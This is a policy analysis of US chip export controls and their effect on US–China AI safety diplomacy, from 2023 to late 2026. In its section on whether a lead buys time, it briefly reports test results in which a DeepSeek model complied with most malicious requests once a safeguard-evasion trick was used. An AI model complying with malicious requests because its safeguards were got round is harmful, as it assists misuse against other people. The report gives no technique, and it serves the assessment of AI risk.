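Defenders of the controls make a weak claim and a strong claim about cooperation. The weak claim is that China worries about dangerous AI for its own reasons, so Washington can restrict chips and discuss safety at the same time. The strong claim is that the controls help, because a large American lead gets Beijing to negotiate and gives American companies time to make their models safe. Some critics of the controls accept the weak claim but reject the strong one.

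### Controls and talks side by side

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans hurt the cause of AI safety in China by describing chip controls as part of it. The essay agrees that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to welcome the controls. Researchers everywhere may want fewer people in charge of powerful AI, but the controls also determine who those people are, and Americans tend to assume it should be them.

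The author still thinks the controls reduce the danger, and that engagement can survive them because different organisations work on each. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, lead the engagement. This separation protects unofficial contacts better than official ones, since in talks between governments the chip rules and the safety proposals come from the same administration. The author concedes that the controls hinder engagement slightly, but would accept much greater harm to it, and ranks controls without engagement above engagement without controls.

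Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, cites a Cold War precedent. American engineers developed permissive action links, which stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on them because both governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from thieves and rogue officers. In his debate with Mallaby, McGuire said that parts of the nuclear non-proliferation regime could also work for AI while the United States and China are "in fierce competition".

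*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the safety talks. It adopts Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts safety measures because it wants to and tells the other about them. The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither Biden nor Xi made his own restraint depend on the other's. If neither side's promises depend on concessions from the other, a new chip rule gives neither a reason to withdraw its promises. The drawback is that parallel action produces only the restraint each government would have chosen anyway.

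Events in November 2026 support the weaker claim, that the controls do not prevent cooperation. A scandal at Nvidia had strengthened calls in Congress for tighter controls, and a Bloomberg columnist thought it had ended what little hope there was for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026) predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the talks would survive. He calls the controls "a policy of the past", so he had no reason to play down the harm they do.

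Six days later, despite the new remote access rule, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Both commitments are vague, and governments rarely cancel a summit days before it starts. The episode is still decent evidence that a new rule doesn't necessarily stop talks, but it doesn't show how much more China might have offered without the rule.

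There are also signs that Chinese concern about AI safety has domestic causes. Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that attention in China has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as developers release agents that act on a user's behalf. Researchers in China published roughly 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But Washington was mostly loosening the controls in those months, so the increase doesn't show what happens when it tightens them.

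### A lead as leverage

McGuire makes the fullest case for the strong claim in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology and fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models. In his view, Chinese leaders will refuse any limit that makes catching up harder as long as they believe they can catch up.

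McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat to their security, so they would find even modest limits on it worth negotiating for. They would also be more likely to keep an agreement, because they would expect superior American models to help Washington catch them cheating. He calls this policy "maximum pressure" and would pair it with talks restricted to safety. He thinks the alternatives are to let China catch up and trust it, or to wait for a disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's mind.

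His support for the controls doesn't depend on this forecast of better diplomacy. He told Mallaby that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than a significant American advantage.

Bessent made a simpler version of the argument during the summit. He said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. His remarks could mean that the lead makes Washington comfortable enough to talk, or that it makes Beijing want to. Lawder, reporting for Reuters, understood Bessent to mean that the lead explains Beijing's interest in guardrails, and only that reading supports McGuire. Domino Theory pointed out that Bessent did not say what part the controls play in keeping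 the lead. His own administration had loosened the controls four months before the summit.

Some first-hand evidence suggests that American pressure gets attention in Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes meetings there with Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and Entity List designations, always in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. The column concludes that Trump's approach is working. But Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. News of the model gave them reason to ask for talks about risk regardless of US chip policy.

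### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the best-known version of the argument about time. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing off overseas data centres to Chinese developers and preventing distillation. It fears that a close race would push companies to rush their releases. It argues that avoiding one would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI and the best chance of productive engagement with China.

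To show what is at stake, Anthropic points out that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites US government tests in which R1-0528, a DeepSeek model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about weak safeguards in China, but they are not evidence that a bigger American lead would make Chinese developers more careful, and Anthropic gives no example of a lead having that effect.

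Anthropic's own handling of Mythos is the best example of a lead giving people time to prepare. In April 2026 the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had already published a comparable model, holding Mythos back would have protected much less.

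But Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. American companies also race each other, and chip controls on China do not slow that race. The strong claim also depends on American companies using their lead for safety work and still keeping it. A company that spends three months on extra tests gives up three months of its lead, yet in Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic does not say how much of the lead American companies should give up for safety.

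Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper Chinese ones that anyone can download. It suggests a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal and wants the government to promote exports of American AI. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies.

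A commercial interest is a reason to want more evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding calls Anthropic's beliefs about competition with China dogma, meaning "unfounded confidence". That is too harsh a description of Anthropic's claims about chips, which it supports with production forecasts and Chinese executives' complaints of a shortage, but it is a reasonable criticism of what Anthropic writes about diplomacy.

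### What the two claims predict

If the weaker claim is right, and the controls do not prevent cooperation, talks should continue when new chip rules are issued. Chinese interest in the talks should depend mainly on events in China, such as a serious accident or a domestic model that alarms its own developers. Repeated cancellations of meetings, each blamed on a new rule, would be evidence against the claim.

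The strong claim is easier to prove wrong. If it is true, China should offer more as the American lead widens, and easing the controls should make Beijing less cooperative if it helps Chinese developers catch up. American companies should also spend longer on tests when they are further ahead.

The 2026 talks fit both claims, because Mythos gave Chinese leaders new reason both to feel behind and to fear AI. A better test will come when Chinese companies build models as dangerous as Mythos. Beijing should then be keener to talk if it mainly fears the technology, but lose interest if it is mainly responding to the American lead. McGuire could object that meetings don't test his view, since he is predicting when China will accept real limits. That is fair, but it also means the 2026 talks can't count as evidence for his view.

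### Trading chips for safety commitments

Both camps have considered a direct exchange in which the United States eases the controls and China makes safety commitments. Mallaby's version, in The Wire China, is modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Each government would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would let companies publish the parameters of dangerous ones. He argues that no other country can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology, so the rest of the world would have to comply. If China wanted looser chip controls in return, he writes, that would be "a trade worth considering".

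Mallaby thinks the United States would give up little by offering chips, because the controls have left China only six months behind. But the offer is useful only if China badly wants the chips. The exchange makes sense if China values access more than the United States values denying it. McGuire expects denial to become more valuable, because each generation of models needs more computing power.

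Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the controls, and that countries increasingly compete by putting AI to use quickly, which doesn't always require the best chips. It adds that Washington's frequent policy changes have left allies unsure what to plan for. Its forecast is a reason to trade chips for safety soon, while China still stands to gain from looser controls, whereas McGuire's is a reason to wait. The article itself does not discuss such a trade.

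Some supporters of safety talks oppose offering China chips in return for cooperation. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He wants the two governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks, while withholding details that could help someone misuse the models. He adds that China has begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said their results resembled his company's. If China is doing such work anyway, Washington has less reason to offer chips in exchange for it.

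McGuire's main objection is that any agreement would be "impossible to verify". That overstates the difficulty of verifying Mallaby's central demand, because other countries would notice if a model's parameters were published. Secret military use would be much harder to detect, as would a laboratory reporting a dangerous model as safe.

Another problem is that chips cannot be recalled. China could break a promise overnight, and the chips it had already received would keep working in its data centres. McGuire told Mallaby that stopping exports would take a few years to have an effect. He acknowledged that renting computing power to Chinese companies would give Washington more control, because it could cut them off at once. Silicon Ranch similarly proposes banning chip sales while allowing broad access to monitored cloud computing, but says China would probably find this condescending. Mallaby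 doubted that cloud companies could tell which accounts were Chinese.

The power to cut off China's chip supply would make a deal safer for Washington, but it also makes American chips unattractive to Beijing. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities would rather put up with weaker domestic chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. MacCarthy is an American inferring Chinese motives, but his account fits the Fudan researchers' objections to the H200 licences and China's decision to block the chips. The licences required the chips to stay inside China, according to AI Central. Beijing would probably prefer chipmaking equipment, which would help it make its own chips, but equipment would be even harder for Washington to take back.

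MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see Mallaby's demand for fewer open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies under the cover of safety. They add that the US government does not restrict open models and encourages American companies to release them. China may restrict its most dangerous models without being asked, and Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models private. Mallaby still wants an agreement, because China might ban a dangerous model at home while letting it circulate abroad.

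### Why a country that is behind may refuse

McGuire's account of Chinese thinking is one of the best arguments against the strong claim that the controls prevent cooperation. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When the Townhall columnist mentioned in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

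Leaders who think this way could easily see limits proposed by a rival two years ahead as a plan to keep China in second place. The further behind they are, the more they would lose by accepting such limits. They might decide to race harder, as DeepSeek did when Mythos appeared.

McGuire answers that a large enough gap would frighten China into wanting limits on American AI. But he also says China would have little leverage by then, and he doesn't explain why Washington would accept limits when it had the least need to.

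The nuclear history he cites doesn't support his argument either. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that their governments signed two agreements within nine months of it. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the years before the crisis, so a lead was not enough to produce an agreement. McGuire reminded Mallaby that China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. By then it had been a nuclear power for almost three decades, and the treaty let it keep its weapons.

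A country that is behind in AI has a reason to refuse limits on what it can build, since they could keep it behind, but that reason doesn't apply to every safety agreement. MacCarthy reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for reporting AI safety incidents. Such a line wouldn't stop China from catching up, so Beijing can accept it whether Chinese models are eight or 24 months behind.

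## Whether the controls hardened China's drive for self-reliance

China was trying to build its own chip industry years before October 2022, so the controls did not start the drive for self-reliance. They may still have strengthened it by leading the government to push harder or by making Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. If they did, the US has less to offer in any trade of chips for safety commitments.

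### The drive before October 2022

In 2014 Beijing created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which finances Chinese chip factories, equipment makers and designers. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan released in 2015, called for breakthroughs in the chips most important to national information security. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, quotes this plan and the two five-year plans that followed.

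China's goals for chips became more specific from one five-year plan to the next. The passage FDD quotes from the 2016–2020 plan lists chips among the industries to develop, alongside 5G and wearable devices. The passage from the 2021–2025 plan names particular inputs, including design tools, key equipment and high-purity materials. Between the two plans, the United States cut off ZTE for three months and put Huawei on the Entity List, so Chinese leaders saw how much damage Washington could do by withholding parts. A few quoted sentences are thin evidence, and Made in China 2025 had already mentioned design tools, but the change is what one would expect after these actions.

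The years just before October 2022 are therefore a poor baseline. Comparing Chinese policy before and after that month can show, at most, what the countrywide controls added to the effect of the ZTE and Huawei cases.

Huawei is the clearest case of a US restriction changing what a Chinese company buys. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere. The company was also removing American hardware and software from its personal computers, which had used Qualcomm and Intel chips. But Huawei had little choice because the restriction had taken away its suppliers, so companies that could still buy from Nvidia are a better guide to how far attitudes changed.

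### What Beijing did next

The state chip fund began a second phase in 2019 and a third in 2024. Each was larger than the one before and came at the fund's usual five-year interval, so the 2024 increase does not by itself show a change of trend. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, held a study session on AI at which Xi again stressed self-reliance. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 keeps chips among its priorities. Given its older aims, China's government would probably have done much of this without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency.

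Beijing's orders to buyers are a bigger departure than its subsidies. According to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), it told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. It also told chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers. Officials reportedly instructed AI developers to use domestic chips for inference (running a trained model). A subsidy helps a domestic chipmaker but leaves buyers free to choose a better foreign chip, whereas these orders put the burden on buyers.

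CSIS also describes a change in research policy. It says the Chinese government used to concentrate on manufacturing because it assumed that Western technology would remain available, and is now committing "massive resources" to its own chip research. If so, this is good evidence that the controls mattered, because they made the old assumption unsafe. But CSIS doesn't give spending figures from before and after the controls. Its main number is that China publishes twice as many papers on chip design and production as the United States, and a single count can't show that anything changed in 2022.

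### The H20

When Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had about $2.5 billion of stock it could not deliver and faced losses of up to $8 billion in the next quarter, according to figures cited by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan. Beijing had allowed H20 purchases, as it had earlier with the A800 and H800.

China's attitude changed after Washington agreed in July to let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume. At the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but officials discouraged companies from buying them. FDD notes that official guidance and state media kept warning against reliance on American chips after Trump authorised licensed sales in August.

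The timing does not fit a simple account of the controls' effect. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's reduced-performance chips for more than two years after October 2022 with little interference from Beijing. Beijing began to resist these purchases when Huawei had a competing product and Washington had just banned a chip and then allowed it again within about three months. Either Huawei's product or Washington's reversal could explain the change. An unreliable supply gives a buyer reason to look for another supplier, but the buyer can switch only if one exists.

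The H20 was also a weak chip, so Beijing gave up relatively little by discouraging it.

### The H200

China gave up more by refusing the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities, which made the chip useful for training AI models. Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales. By May 2026, Alibaba, Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance and several other companies reportedly had clearance from Washington to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

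In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. According to AsiaOne's account of the report, total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

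The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips came in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), China was issuing import licences case by case, and most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

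Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts cast some doubt on the size of the stockpile. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far less than the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold or the estimate is too high. On either set of figures, mainland buyers appear to have received a small part of what Washington had approved.

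On 17 November, the day after BIS released the remote access rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. Beijing's import limits are one obvious explanation, but Nvidia was also under pressure at home. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive amid a scandal the week before, and the board had begun directly overseeing export compliance. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

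The halt may not last. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia also forecast no data-centre revenue from China in August, when the first H200s shipped. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended in October. But the new compliance pressure makes unexpected sales less likely this time. On 22 November, Bessent said Washington wanted to know who at Nvidia had been aware of possible compliance failures. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said such pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

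From May to early November, Beijing was the main obstacle to sales that Washington had approved. After 17 November, low imports are no longer strong evidence of what Beijing wants, because Nvidia isn't shipping the chips.

### FDD and CSIS on the cause

FDD considers it a myth that export controls merely encourage China to develop its own chips. It points to China's 2014 chip fund and old plans for self-reliance, and argues that the controls make those plans harder to carry out by restricting lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and design software. CSIS argues that the controls led China to mount an "all-out, government-backed effort" to become self-sufficient, which could produce breakthroughs that let it leap ahead.

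| | FDD | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| When the drive began | By 2014, long before the controls | Before the controls, which made China double down |
| Main evidence | The chip fund, Made in China 2025 and five-year plans | Progress by Huawei, SMIC, memory makers and research laboratories since the restrictions |
| Effect of the controls | They raise costs and delay success | They disrupted the industry briefly, then intensified its efforts |
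| Recommendation | Keep targeted controls | Keep some controls, but spend more on American industry and research |

CSIS and FDD disagree less than their conclusions suggest. CSIS says that China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily, and FDD's history of the policy does not rule out a greater effort after 2022. Their real disagreement is about whether the extra effort will succeed despite the missing equipment.

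Both arguments also have gaps. FDD shows that China's aim of self-reliance is old, but its list of plans is weak evidence of how hard officials pursued them. CSIS credits the restrictions with prompting the Chinese achievements that followed, but doesn't show what the same companies would have achieved without the restrictions. Some of its examples, such as a carbon nanotube chip, are laboratory results a long way from mass production. Another example is the memory maker ChangXin, which helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5% in five years, but by CSIS's timescale that growth started well before October 2022.

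Liu and Lee also argue that controls often boost Chinese research and self-reliance, but their legal analysis can't measure the size of the effect. A study of individual companies could come closer by comparing those that lost an American supplier with similar ones that did not, tracking both groups' research spending and patents from several years before the restriction. Even then, a rise in patents could reflect new subsidies, since Beijing directs money to the industries Washington restricts.

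Both sides can explain the H200 episode, so it doesn't settle the argument. Beijing had reason to keep the chips out once domestic ones were tolerable, whether it had always wanted independence or had concluded from the controls that American supplies were unsafe. FDD predicted that Beijing would treat access as temporary. But it also expected Chinese companies to stockpile American parts if the controls went away, and in 2026 Beijing instead kept most of the H200s from reaching them.

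Bresnick's view fits the episode best. He thinks China will keep subsidising its chipmakers whatever Washington does now, because it knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time, and "a temporary pause does not change that expectation". Tightening or loosening the controls would therefore have little effect on the drive for self-reliance. Bresnick uses this to argue for strict controls, but it also means that the earlier restrictions may have had a lasting effect that Washington cannot undo by issuing licences.

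### What market share shows

If the controls had changed the trend, state spending should have grown faster after 2022 than before and shifted towards the inputs the controls cut off. Chinese chipmakers should also have gained market share more quickly, even when Nvidia could sell freely. Companies that could buy foreign chips should have started choosing domestic ones.

Chinese companies have gained share in China's AI-chip market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the market research company IDC for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, and three other Chinese companies had 12% between them. Five of the six largest suppliers were therefore Chinese, with a combined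 47%. Smaller Chinese makers probably bring the domestic share above half, compared with about 41% in 2025 as a whole.

But these figures come from a period when the United States was restricting Nvidia's sales and China was discouraging them. Nvidia's shipments fell by roughly 530,000, about twice as much as Huawei's rose, so buyers switching to Huawei cannot explain the whole drop. Almost no H200s had arrived by June. Under these conditions, we would expect the domestic share to rise even if every buyer still preferred Nvidia.

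The figures also count chips regardless of how powerful they are, so Chinese chips could easily make up most of the units but a minority of the computing power. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share or whether they included its newest ones, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). In July, Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) found that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

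### What companies buy when they can

Purchases are better evidence of what companies want. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than Nvidia's best chips and comply with the US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. All suppliers together had shipped only about 2 million data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to IDC. Four years after the first controls, China's largest internet companies were still ready to spend heavily on American chips.

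Prices also suggest that Huawei's chips don't meet all of buyers' needs. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the controls still cover, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote access rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The rule also restricts sales to several other countries, so not all of that revenue would come from Chinese demand, but the estimate suggests that much of it would.

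Chinese companies now run more of their finished models on domestic chips, and Alibaba and Baidu both supply AI chips of their own. Fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips gave them a reason to do so, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips without facing any export controls. Domestic chips may now be good enough for companies to choose them freely for inference, which can be spread over many weaker chips. Beijing has implicitly conceded that they are not good enough for training by letting in some H200s for that purpose.

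The controls have probably changed what the Chinese government will impose on its companies more than what the companies would choose. Beijing has long aimed to replace foreign chips, but it began keeping out chips that its leading AI developers want only after Washington had shown that it might stop sales at any time. That weakens the case for trading chips for safety commitments. ByteDance and Alibaba might welcome such a deal, but the Chinese government would have to make the commitments, and it was already turning away most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell.

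## Official US–China talks on AI before and after each tightening

The US and Chinese governments have held two known rounds of official talks on AI, in May 2024 and September 2026. Their presidents have also reached understandings about AI at five summits, two of which Xi attended less than a month after a new chip rule. No round of talks took place in 2025, after the December 2024 controls, but the evidence suggests that Washington let the talks lapse.

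| Date | Event | Latest change in the chip rules | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside summit: agreement to hold expert talks | Tightened four weeks earlier | A promise to attend (step 1) |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Tightened seven months earlier | Attending (1), with some discussion of frontier risk (2) |
| November 2024 | Lima summit: human control of nuclear weapons | Tightened 13 months earlier, and again about two weeks later | Specific agreement (3) |
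| 2025 | No official talks | Tightened in April, loosened from July | None |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit: agreement to restart talks | Loosened four months earlier | A promise to attend (1) |
| 19–20 September 2026 | AI exchange during trade talks | Loosened eight months earlier | Attending (1), and at least some discussion (2) |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit: regular dialogue and incident channel | Loosened eight months earlier | Specific agreement, loosely worded (3) |
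| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit: "minimum guardrails" and military AI | Tightened three days earlier | Between discussion (2) and specific agreement (3) |

### Woodside, November 2023

When BIS released the first countrywide rule in October 2022, the two governments had no AI talks for Beijing to cancel. The next major rule came out on 17 October 2023. China attended Britain's Bletchley summit on AI safety in early November, and Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, four weeks after the rule. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet about the risks of advanced AI.

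In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times he believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced in principle that the two countries had to cooperate. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans. He also said that Chinese officials "naturally" suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The chip controls may have added to this general wariness without being its only source.

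### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The Geneva talks lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) noted that the officials were mid-level and that both governments had kept expectations low. The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Instead, each government published its own summary, or readout.

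Both readouts describe a constructive exchange about the risks of AI and what each government was doing about them. The Americans mentioned "AI safety and risk management" and keeping lines of communication open. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full, lists China's general principles and calls for the United Nations to lead AI governance. Neither government mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the readouts alone are poor evidence that the two sides discussed frontier risk.

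Each government's account also included a complaint that the other's left out. The White House said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China), but a spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). China said it had taken a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The Chinese word translated as "pressure" is *daya* (suppression), which China's spokespeople use to describe the chip rules.

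This protest is one sentence long in the Chinese text and doesn't mention chips. It probably refers mainly to the chip controls, but it may also refer to the limits on American investment in Chinese AI that Biden ordered in August 2023. In the next paragraph, China reaffirmed its commitment to what the two presidents had agreed at Woodside.

People who attended the meeting say chips were a much larger part of it. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer also thinks the Chinese came to get the controls lifted. The newspaper did not identify the four, but the one participant it named was an American, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. No comparably detailed Chinese account has appeared, so this version of the meeting may be one-sided.

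It also omits that, according to the Japan Times, officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese officials took the nuclear danger seriously but regarded runaway AI as speculation. In that case, the Geneva talks reached the second step of the scale on one frontier risk, nuclear war, but not on runaway AI.

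The make-up of the delegations only partly supports the claim that China came to the talks because of chips. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. Geopolitechs pointed out that the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance, and concluded that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as part of its relations with the United States, and AI safety as secondary.

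But Yang also brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. The Chinese commerce ministry, which usually leads the protests against export controls, is on neither government's list. If Beijing had expected to bargain over chips, it would probably have sent someone from that ministry. The delegation seems better suited to complaining about the controls and explaining Chinese regulation than to negotiating over chips or comparing tests for dangerous AI abilities.

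The US Commerce Department sent officials. It administers the controls but also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, so their presence doesn't show that Washington was ready to discuss chips.

Geopolitechs suggests another reason why the two sides talked past each other. Some Chinese experts thought China was already ahead in regulating AI, since its companies had to label AI-generated content, check their training data and undergo safety assessments. The United States had no comparable law and relied on voluntary promises. Officials who shared this view would have had reason to discount American advice on safety even without the chip controls.

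### The Lima statement, November 2024

China protested at Geneva but later agreed to meet again. In late August 2024, Wang Yi told Sullivan in Beijing that the United States should stop its economic and technological suppression of China. According to the Chinese summary translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two still agreed to arrange another round of AI talks. A month earlier, Beijing had suspended separate arms-control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The new round of AI talks did not take place before Biden left office.

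At their November meeting in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, an American official had publicly urged China in May to match a 2022 US commitment to this. China therefore accepted an American request on AI while the chip controls were fully in force.

The official talks may not deserve most of the credit for the agreement on human control of nuclear launches. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, led the American side of an unofficial dialogue on military AI with Tsinghua University. He said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the dialogue's participants had already found common ground on the issue. AI Safety in China, however, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the agreement. Sullivan thought the agreement mattered mainly because it showed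 the two countries "could actually do something on AI".

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either military could still use AI in early-warning systems, for example. Some reports suggest it is broader, including the Los Angeles Times, which described it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Chinese readers in May 2026 that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and recommended agreeing on more detailed red lines.

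BIS released its memory and equipment controls on 2 December, about two weeks after the Lima meeting. China protested, but there is no sign that it withdrew from the nuclear statement, and in 2026 Sun was still treating the statement as a basis for further agreements.

### Which side let the talks lapse in 2025

Sullivan said he had advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more "laissez-faire" view and "didn't seem particularly interested". As a Biden official, he had a motive to blame his successors.

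Other evidence supports him, however. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published in April 2025 by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, noted that the administration had not indicated whether it planned to continue the talks. The paper also described Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit as a sign that Washington might move away from international governance. RSIS had warned a year earlier that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Even in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

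No evidence has emerged that China refused to meet in 2025. Its last published position was the August 2024 agreement to hold another round of talks. But Beijing doesn't appear to have pressed for one, which fits Sullivan's impression that it felt little urgency.

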